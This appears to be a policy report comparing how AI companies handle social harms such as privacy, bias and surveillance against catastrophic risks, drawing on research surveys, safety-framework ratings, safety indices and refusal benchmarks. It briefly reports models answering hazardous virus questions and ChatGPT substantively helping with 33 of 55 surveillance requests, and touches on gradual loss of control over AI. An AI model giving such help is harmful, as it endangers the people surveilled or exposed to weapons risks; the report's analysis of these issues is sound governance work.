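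Legal penalties can have a similar effect. OpenAI wrote its second framework to match legal requirements, and Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the first. The second framework lacks, for example, the promise to stop further development at the Critical level. If a company can be fined only for breaking the promises in one document, its lawyers will naturally keep those promises modest.

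These are good reasons to let companies choose their methods, but weaker reasons to let them judge the results. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' arguments for safety are adequate. It explains its limited use of outside reviewers by saying that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work. That explanation is reasonable for catastrophic risk but much weaker for privacy and discrimination, where data protection authorities, civil rights lawyers and firms such as BSR have done similar work for years.

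## What do studies of company practice show?

Companies mostly judge their own results, but outsiders can measure some of what they do. Researchers have examined the papers companies publish, the tests they report with each model, the commitments in their safety frameworks, and how their models behave. Social harms get little attention in the papers and reported tests. But in one large test of model behaviour, all eight models refused requests involving surveillance and other societal risks more often than requests involving cyberattacks and operational misuse.

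### What companies research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using keyword searches and an OpenAI model, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a company with two of four authors got credit for half a paper.

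By this count, 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were about safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities gave far more weight to ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for eight areas in which a deployed model could do serious harm. These areas accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The table shows their counts converted to rates per 1,000 papers.

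| Area | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Behaviour, such as flattery, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published twice as much as universities on accuracy, which their customers notice, but a third as much on misinformation, which mostly hurts people who aren't their customers. This fits the researchers' view that commercial interests influence what companies study.

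The 4% figure is less damning than it sounds because it is a share of all research on generative AI, including work on making models more capable, so any single group of harms would look small. Universities, which have no product to protect, reached only 6%. They may lack the data, since companies hold nearly all the records of how people use deployed models.

The eight areas also leave out privacy and surveillance, so the count is a poor measure of work on civil liberties. And papers are an imperfect guide to a company's work. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it was keeping research from competitors.

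Staff numbers would show priorities more directly, but companies rarely give them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, includes a survey question about the size of technical safety teams. Five companies returned the survey, and only China's Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Even full answers wouldn't have shown how many people work on discrimination or privacy, because the question covered subjects such as alignment and dangerous capabilities.

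### What developers report about their models

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly studies and rankings by outsiders. They looked for seven social impacts and scored each from 0 to 3:

- **0:** the report has no evaluation of the subject.
- **1:** it has a vague mention, such as "we check for bias".
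- **2:** it gives a concrete result but little about the method.
- **3:** it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context.

Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. On 390 items that two people scored independently, they gave the same score 85% of the time, which is good for this kind of judgement.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. The developers' average includes some reports they published later. Their reports issued with new models averaged only 0.56.

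The comparison with outside studies is somewhat unfair to developers, because their reports got a zero for every subject they left out, while outside studies were scored only on the subjects they evaluated. The 186 release reports were each scored on seven subjects, and 873 of the 1,302 scores were zeros. The other 429 average about 1.7, so developers who covered a subject typically reported a little less than a bare test result. Omitted subjects explain more of the gap than poor reporting does.

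| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Anthropic (9 models) | OpenAI (17) | Google (15) | Meta (8) | xAI (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.33 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 0 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0 |
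| Privacy | 83% | 0.11 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's privacy score of 0.11 reflects one vague mention across nine models. Privacy here means whether a model leaks personal information, for example by repeating memorised training data. It doesn't cover how long a company keeps people's chats, which King and colleagues studied through privacy terms. A company could therefore score badly here and still protect its users' data.

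Reuel and colleagues found that reporting had declined, especially on the environment and bias. The average score for reporting on environmental cost fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Meta described its bias tests in some detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent model in the study.

Reporting partly recovered in the last quarter. The average over all seven subjects rose from 0.28 to 0.66, bias from 0.32 to 1.09, and privacy from zero to 0.64, but environmental reporting kept falling. It is too early to call this a trend because the quarter had only 11 models, half as many as the one before. Three thorough reports would have been enough to produce the whole rise in privacy.

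Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader but less detailed. Its 2024 edition scored the developers of 14 models on 100 indicators covering the whole process of making and supplying a model. Reuel and colleagues point out that it groups risk tests together rather than scoring each type of risk, with indicators such as whether a developer reports an evaluation of unintentional harm. A company could presumably earn that point by reporting a test for bias, even if it never tested for privacy.

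Neither project compares social harms with technical risks. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with outside testers on subjects such as biosecurity. Companies with detailed safety frameworks probably describe their weapons tests more fully than their privacy tests, but these scores can't prove it. Researchers could check this fairly easily by applying the same 0–3 scale to the weapons sections of the same reports.

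### Why developers leave tests out

In September 2025 Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people involved in developing, evaluating or governing models at companies and nonprofits. One person from a company said that bias wasn't a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental effects because they didn't want to look bad.

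The first of these interviewees also said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, directly affect business metrics or are legally required. This would explain why sensitive content gets the most attention. Business customers worry that their chatbot will insult someone in public, and a screenshot can embarrass the company within hours, whereas slightly worse answers to speakers of one dialect can go unnoticed for years.

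Other interviewees blamed a lack of good tests and of people to run them. Those are fair excuses for subjects such as bias, which depends heavily on context, and privacy leakage, which researchers disagree about how to measure. They are unconvincing for environmental impact, because developers used to publish figures on it and then stopped.

Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, and most of the people interviewed came from Europe and North America. But employees have little reason to invent motives that make their own industry look bad, so their accounts deserve some weight.

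Outsiders can fill in some of what developers omit. They have tested many models for bias and harmful content, often in more detail than the developers did. They can't do the same for working conditions, because only the developer knows whom it hired and what it paid them. Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations of working conditions.

### How good are the frameworks for technical risks?

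AI companies' procedures for technical risks are not excellent by the standards of older industries, which makes their neglect of social harms look less bad by comparison. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process.

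Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore close much of the shortfall without new science, by copying provisions their competitors have already written. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow the most from other industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

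Two of the findings help explain why surveillance and discrimination are so often missing. No company commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they leave risks out. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for choosing risks but don't show how the risks they exclude fail those criteria. If a company doesn't have to justify an omission, it can leave out a harm without deciding whether it is serious.

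SaferAI's own standard is narrow too. Its researchers suggest that frameworks cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Cohere therefore probably earned little credit for including discrimination and child sexual exploitation, although it also did badly on the other parts of the assessment.

These percentages rate companies' written frameworks, not how well companies follow them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework had committed it to sharing test results. A careful company with a short framework would score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's score doesn't reflect the rewrite of February 2026. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

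### Nine companies' grades

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on evidence it had gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts in AI and its governance used 37 indicators in six areas, and no company got an overall grade above C+. Nine of the indicators concern "current harms":

- four sets of standard tests of how models behave
- protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards
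- watermarks that identify AI-generated text and images
- user privacy
- the company's record on serious incidents
- military use

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The table also includes the grades for safety frameworks.

| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
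| Anthropic | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Meta | D- | F | C- |
| Z.ai | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Seven companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, and xAI and Mistral failed both. These grades don't necessarily contradict the claim that companies handle technical risks better, because doing well on existential safety requires a credible plan for controlling systems that nobody has built yet, while doing well on current harms mostly requires a model that passes existing tests.

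The safety framework grades are a better comparison, because they cover what companies have written down about severe risks. Of the five companies that had published frameworks by then, OpenAI, Meta and xAI got a higher grade for their frameworks than for current harms, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind got the same grade for both. This fits the view that companies have better procedures for technical risks, though the experts thought those procedures fell far short of what the most extreme risks require.

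Even this comparison is rough, because not every expert graded every area and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. A C in one area may therefore reflect a stricter standard than a C in another.

The "current harms" category is also a poor measure of social harms. Some of its tests cover technical risks, such as whether a model answers dangerous questions about viruses. The Future of Life Institute also admits that the category leaves out much of the damage people suffer, including the concentration of power and the erosion of users' independent thinking.

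Two of the indicators concern civil liberties more directly. For privacy, the institute recorded whether each company trains on users' conversations by default and whether customers can run its best model on their own machines. All nine companies train on consumers' conversations by default, so they differ only on the second measure, which favours companies that publish their model weights, such as DeepSeek. But publishing the weights counts against a company under another indicator, because anyone can then remove the model's safeguards.

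The military indicator covers surveillance, targeting and autonomous weapons. The experts explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, and criticised the company's "questionable military engagements". The institute cites Washington Post reporting that Claude may have been involved in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The strike killed at least 175 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. As of June, the US military was still investigating, and Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved. When asked about the company's possible role in such a strike, Dario Amodei said that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a person had made the final decision.

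Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms. The experts may have been right to rank it first, since it had strong test results and had refused to support domestic surveillance. But readers can learn very little about a possible role in a massacre, or about test scores and watermarks, from a single letter that combines them. The other companies also sell to armed forces or face American allegations that they help China's military, so the grades don't compare military work on equal terms.

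### How models behave on both kinds of harm

AIR-Bench, one of the tests in the index, comes close to directly comparing social and technical harms. It consists of 5,694 requests that break company policies or the principles behind new regulations, and it measures how often a model properly refuses them. The Future of Life Institute gives results for eight companies' models but had none for Meta's.

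| Company | Cyberattacks and operational misuse | Societal risks, such as surveillance | Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 94% | 94% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 81% | 82% | 85% |
| xAI | 78% | 80% | 89% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 79% | 86% |
| Z.ai | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 78% | 92% | 94% |
| Mistral | 21% | 27% | 40% |

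Every model did worst on requests about cyberattacks and operational misuse. Anthropic's model failed to refuse 25% of these requests, but only 6% of those about societal risks. If companies had trained their models mainly to resist technical misuse and treated civil liberties as an afterthought, the models should have failed more often on societal risks than on technical misuse.

Some of the difference may come from the requests. Companies want their models to help security professionals, who often ask much the same things as criminals, while few honest customers need help with stalking someone. The test shows that models usually recognise an openly abusive request, which is the easiest part of the problem, but it misses surveillance split into many small requests and discrimination that appears only in the totals for each group.

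A long framework doesn't guarantee good results on the risks it covers, either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all list biological weapons as a severe risk, but their models' results differed widely on another test in the index, which poses hazardous, expert-level questions about viruses. Anthropic's model scored 42%, OpenAI's 84% and Google's 99.5%. The Future of Life Institute treats lower figures as better, so they appear to show how often a model answered. The companies may use separate filters in their products that the test didn't cover.

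Results also vary widely with the choice of test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.99 out of 1 on BBQ, a test of social discrimination, but only 0.40 for fairness on TrustLLM, another of the four sets of tests. A company and its critics could therefore accurately cite very different scores for the same model. Google's model has a score of 0.00 on BBQ, which would be worse than guessing. But its average for the set that includes BBQ matches the average of the other four scores in that set, so the zero probably stands for a missing result.

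### Attention, disclosure and results

Research papers are evidence of what a company pays attention to, release reports are evidence of what it discloses, and tests of models are evidence of the results it achieves. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with the White House commitments.

The table below compares privacy reporting with test results. The first column gives the average level of detail in developers' privacy reporting, as scored by Reuel and colleagues. The second gives newer models' privacy scores on TrustLLM, which tests whether models leak or mishandle personal information.

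| Company | Detail of privacy reporting (0 to 3) | Privacy test result (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Alibaba | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0.59 |
| xAI | 0 | 0.56 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0.42 |

Google described its privacy tests in the most detail, but its model did worse than six of the other seven companies' models. Z.ai's model did better than Google's, though Z.ai had reported nothing on privacy for any of its seven models in the study. Among these eight companies, reporting on privacy did not predict how well a model did, but the two columns cover different generations of models, and eight companies are too few to establish a pattern.

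Neither column covers how safely a company stores what people write, so a company whose model has a perfect privacy score could still leave it exposed. Researchers at the security firm Wiz, for example, found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records that included users' chats.

Disclosure is still valuable because outsiders can criticise and repeat a published test. But a law that only required companies to publish a privacy test would mainly raise the numbers in the first column. To raise the numbers in the second column, the law would also have to name the test and the score a model needs before release, much as companies already do for some weapons risks.

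## Should social harms and catastrophic risks be weighed in one framework?

People who call for one framework may mean that companies should put surveillance through the same procedure as weapons, with tests, thresholds and sign-off before release. They may also mean that companies should compare the two on a common scale, and say how much lost privacy is as bad as a given chance of a pandemic. A common scale is much harder to defend than a shared procedure.

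### The case for keeping them apart

Extinction is permanent, which is a strong reason to put it first. A parliament can replace a privacy law that fails, but no law helps after extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, the point at which humanity fails for good. But most of the events on companies' lists are not permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates a disaster that people survive and recover from, even a civilisation-scale one, from a permanent collapse. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, yet the economy would probably recover within a few years, while a dictatorship that used AI to find every opponent might last for generations.

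Companies also want to focus on a few risks. In a passage that Stelling and colleagues reproduce, Meta promises to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes instead of "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". Reviewers can probably handle three risks better than thirty. But "theoretical" describes social harms poorly. Nobody is known to have killed thousands with a pathogen that AI helped to make, while people have already used Grok to digitally undress thousands of real people in images.

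A threshold also requires something measurable. A biologist can grade a model's advice on growing a virus, but whether a model discriminates depends partly on who uses it and for what. That makes it hard to write a single discrimination threshold for a general-purpose model. This difficulty is a weaker reason to exclude all social harms, because companies accept rough measures for other risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly chance of disaster, unlike practice in aviation and nuclear power.

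Laws and regulators already cover privacy and discrimination. Marsh, a critic of the focus on catastrophe, made this point in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch just after the Bletchley summit. Marsh argued that existing harms to migrants, welfare claimants and others "are not novel, and don't demand innovation", but require governments and companies to respect existing human rights more closely. If a landlord's software rejects black tenants, a court can already order him to stop and compensate them. The law helps much less when the victims never find out about the harm, or when the law permits it, as it arguably does when American agencies buy location records.

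Some people think companies should not set social policy. The Pentagon said much the same about Anthropic, and OpenAI wants solutions to persuasion "at a systemic or societal level". The objection is strong where citizens reasonably disagree, for example about whether a university should favour applicants from poor families. A company that wrote its own answer into a release test would be deciding the matter for millions of people. But the objection is weak against a limit on helping governments jail their critics, because most states have promised in treaties not to jail them.

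### The case for joining them

Social harms already have victims. Marsh points to harmful automated decisions about welfare payments, credit scores and students' education. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. That is a good reply to the editorial, and equally to a company that tracks only catastrophes. Still, the fact that a harm is happening now is a better reason to give it money and staff than to include it in a release procedure, since a company that knows its model marks down female applicants, for example, should fix it this week.

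Work on harms outside the formal procedure may also be the first to lose staff when money is short. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) suggests one reason: a failure that leaves a clear record is easier to reproduce, compare and "assign to a team" than a slow change in what users believe or how much they rely on a chatbot. Once a company has published a threshold for biological risk, it needs a team to run the tests, and cutting that team could break a public promise in a way that cutting a researcher who studies loneliness would not. This argument from incentives is plausible, but companies don't publish the budgets needed to test it.

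Supporters of a joint framework add that counting only deaths and dollars leaves out lost liberty. The example of 50,000 jailed critics showed that they are right, but it is hard to say what the company should count instead.

### How small harms could add up

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the usual division between social harms and catastrophic risks rests on too narrow a view of how catastrophes happen. In the "decisive" view, a superintelligent system abruptly ends or cripples humanity. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken the institutions people need to recover. A shock that a healthier society would have absorbed then causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission seems minor.

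Her main example is set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has led people to censor themselves, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home and broken infrastructure to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

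Modest damage to several institutions can greatly raise the chance that an abuse of power gets past all of them. Suppose that a court, a newspaper and an election authority would each stop a particular abuse 90% of the time, and that they fail independently. All three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 1 in 1,000. If AI helps to weaken them so that each stops the abuse only 70% of the time, all three fail in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 of cases, or 27 in 1,000, which is 27 times as often.

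Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. But the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that societies can't recover from them. She also responds to the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, arguing that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should look for early signs of instability. She acknowledges that systems for detecting these signs still need a lot of development.

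Jedlička (2026) makes a more damaging criticism in *Why do we need social singularity*, arguing that Kasirzadeh counts only the feedback that makes things worse and leaves out the feedback that slows the decline. People who lose their jobs or privacy may organise, protest and elect governments that restrict AI. A society that slid towards collapse without meaningful opposition would be very unusual.

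The accumulative argument is therefore much more convincing about broken institutions than about the end of civilisation. But a company doesn't need to accept that civilisation could end to act, since OpenAI's own threshold is thousands of deaths rather than extinction. Even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to care about social harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that present harms can magnify other dangers. For instance, an engineered virus would probably kill more people in a country where AI-generated falsehoods had destroyed trust in doctors.

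A release threshold would not necessarily prevent this kind of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that gradual loss of control involves many AI systems and no single defining event, which means much of the work of preventing it has to happen as society adopts the technology. A developer can test whether its model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but not what twenty companies' models will together do to a labour market over ten years.

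Li and colleagues describe a similar problem in one hypothetical user's conversations with a chatbot. The user repeatedly asks whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the user may find it harder to consider any other explanation. The researchers stress that repeated use can also help people. To find out which happens, a company would have to follow users over time.

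### Repression belongs on both lists

AI-enabled repression is hard to place if social harms and catastrophic risks are listed separately. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) includes global totalitarianism among five risks to civilisation, alongside biological weapons and AI systems with dangerous goals. He writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he is worried about autonomous weapon swarms, mass surveillance, years of personalised propaganda and AI that gives strategic advice. Anthropic's scaling policy, however, has no capability threshold for any of these.

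A secret police force that reads everyone's messages violates people's rights from the first day. If it also uses the messages to arrest anyone who organises against the government, citizens may lose the means to end the surveillance. The main reason for treating catastrophes separately is that they can't be reversed, and that is also a reason to count this kind of surveillance among them.

AI could make police states harder to bring down. East Germany's collapsed in 1989 even though its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees for 16 million people. A state that relies on that many employees can lose their loyalty. AI could do much of their work, and it won't refuse unless somebody has trained it to.

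### A calculation without an agreed exchange rate

Suppose a company can fund only one of two new safeguards this year. The first would remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that its model helps someone kill 10 million people. The second would prevent a year-long loss of privacy that is otherwise certain to affect 100 million people.

A common method is to multiply the size of each harm by its probability. A safeguard that eliminates a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10 million deaths prevents 10,000 expected deaths. To compare it with a safeguard that protects privacy, a company has to decide how many people's loss of privacy is as bad as one death.

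| Privacy losses as bad as one death | The 100 million losses are as bad as | Which harm is worse? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 deaths | The loss of privacy, by a factor of 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 deaths | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 100 deaths | The risk of catastrophe, by a factor of 100 |

Nobody has agreed on this rate, and it is hard to see who could. If each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, 10,000 deaths take away 400,000 years of life. Divided among 100 million people, that is 0.004 years each, so at the break-even rate a year of one person's privacy is worth about a day and a half of life.

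"Loss of privacy" covers harms so different that no single rate for weighing it against other harms could be right for all of them. Most people would probably refuse to make a large sacrifice to stop a supermarket from recording their shopping, but many would gladly make the same sacrifice to stop a secret police force from reading their messages.

The probability matters just as much. If the true chance of the attack is 1 in 100,000, the expected deaths fall to 100 and the break-even rate rises to a million. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened. The method also treats 10 million deaths in one disaster as no worse than 10 million separate deaths, although the disaster might also cause governments and hospitals to collapse.

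On a rights-based view, the company shouldn't make this exchange at all, and the UN guide rules out such offsetting. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of language models against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, notes that international law allows no balancing for slavery, torture or arbitrary deprivation of liberty. Privacy can be balanced, so a state may tap a suspect's phone if the intrusion is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

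The 10 million people have a right to life, so a rights-based view doesn't put privacy above lives. It requires the company to address both harms. If the company can't address both at once, the UN method is to start with the more severe one, and a low probability alone doesn't lower a severe harm's priority. The company would probably start with the attack, because death is irreversible. It could decide this without assigning a value to privacy, and it would still owe the other 100 million people a safeguard.

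### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

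As intended, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
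| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |

Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Only the 0.42-point fall in May suggests distraction, but it narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. In June, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

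This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias. We can infer little from it about companies, because a survey participant can worry about both kinds of harm at once, while a safety team that spends its week on biological tests can't spend the same week on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

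Critics have offered some evidence about institutions, but it is weak. Marsh notes that technology companies spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while a leading fund for civil society groups working on AI spent about €2 million a year. This comparison doesn't show that talk of catastrophe diverted the money, because technology companies also lobby about tax, competition and much else.

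Some critics argue that talk of extinction risk creates hype and investment, which distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument and suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. The company employees whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave other reasons for neglecting bias, such as the political climate and the lack of commercial benefit.

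Talking about social harms may help campaigners against catastrophic risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, but that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Rights assessments before release

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is a model for one kind of combined framework. It requires certain organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk AI system. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends the same steps more widely: identify the people affected, describe the foreseeable effects, plan oversight, and reconsider the project if nobody can control the risk. The organisation should repeat the assessment whenever the model or its use changes materially.

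The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, and a developer would find it harder to carry out. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) show what a test of the model itself might involve. They choose a specific use, identify the tasks that could affect people's rights, and measure how often the model fails, how badly and for whom. In their example, five models wrote political news about Donald Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets. A model could harm readers' access to information by repeating the claim as fact, leaving it out, or denying it without evidence.

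The results apply only to the use tested. A model that writes careful news stories may still be a biased judge of asylum claims, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. A developer that tested ten uses against five rights before each of six releases a year would have to do 300 assessments annually. Raman and colleagues also leave out remediability, one of the UN's three measures of severity, when they score models. Remediability depends, for example, on whether a newspaper has an editor who will catch the mistake.

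The Council of Europe has a method, HUDERIA, for assessing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) finds that HUDERIA gives assessors no empirical basis for judging whether a model can reason about the rights involved. A developer could reasonably begin such assessments with a few uses that can ruin someone's life, such as policing, asylum and welfare.

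### A threshold for surveillance

A company could instead add surveillance to its existing list of dangerous capabilities, but tests for it are at an early stage. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, knew of no earlier benchmark devoted to surveillance and based on how people carry it out in practice. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of their 55 plainly worded requests. They caution that this rate describes only their own set, because the range of possible requests is unlimited. The rate also measures how often ChatGPT helps, while a threshold would need a measure of ability, such as how accurately a model links scattered records to the right person.

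Two other difficulties are more serious. First, much surveillance uses ordinary skills that current models already have, such as transcription, translation and summarising, so a low threshold would cover almost every model and a high one might trigger safeguards too late. Second, the usual safeguard for a dangerous capability is to give it only to trusted users, who in biology might include government laboratories. But the government is often the danger in mass surveillance, so the company would need other safeguards, such as limits on bulk processing or an independent overseer who can check usage records.

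### Shared information and separate triggers

Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, rather than a single procedure. Financial regulators watch for risks that build up across banks in much the same way. This suits social harms and catastrophic risks better than judging both by a release test, but the network would need data from competing companies and somebody with the authority to act on a warning.

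A company could also widen its definition of severe harm without deciding how to weigh one kind of harm against another. OpenAI's definition already has separate thresholds for casualties and economic damage, so the company doesn't have to put a dollar value on a life. It could add a third threshold, such as the political imprisonment of 10,000 people. That number would be arbitrary and unpleasant to choose, but the same is true of California's threshold of 50 deaths and injuries.
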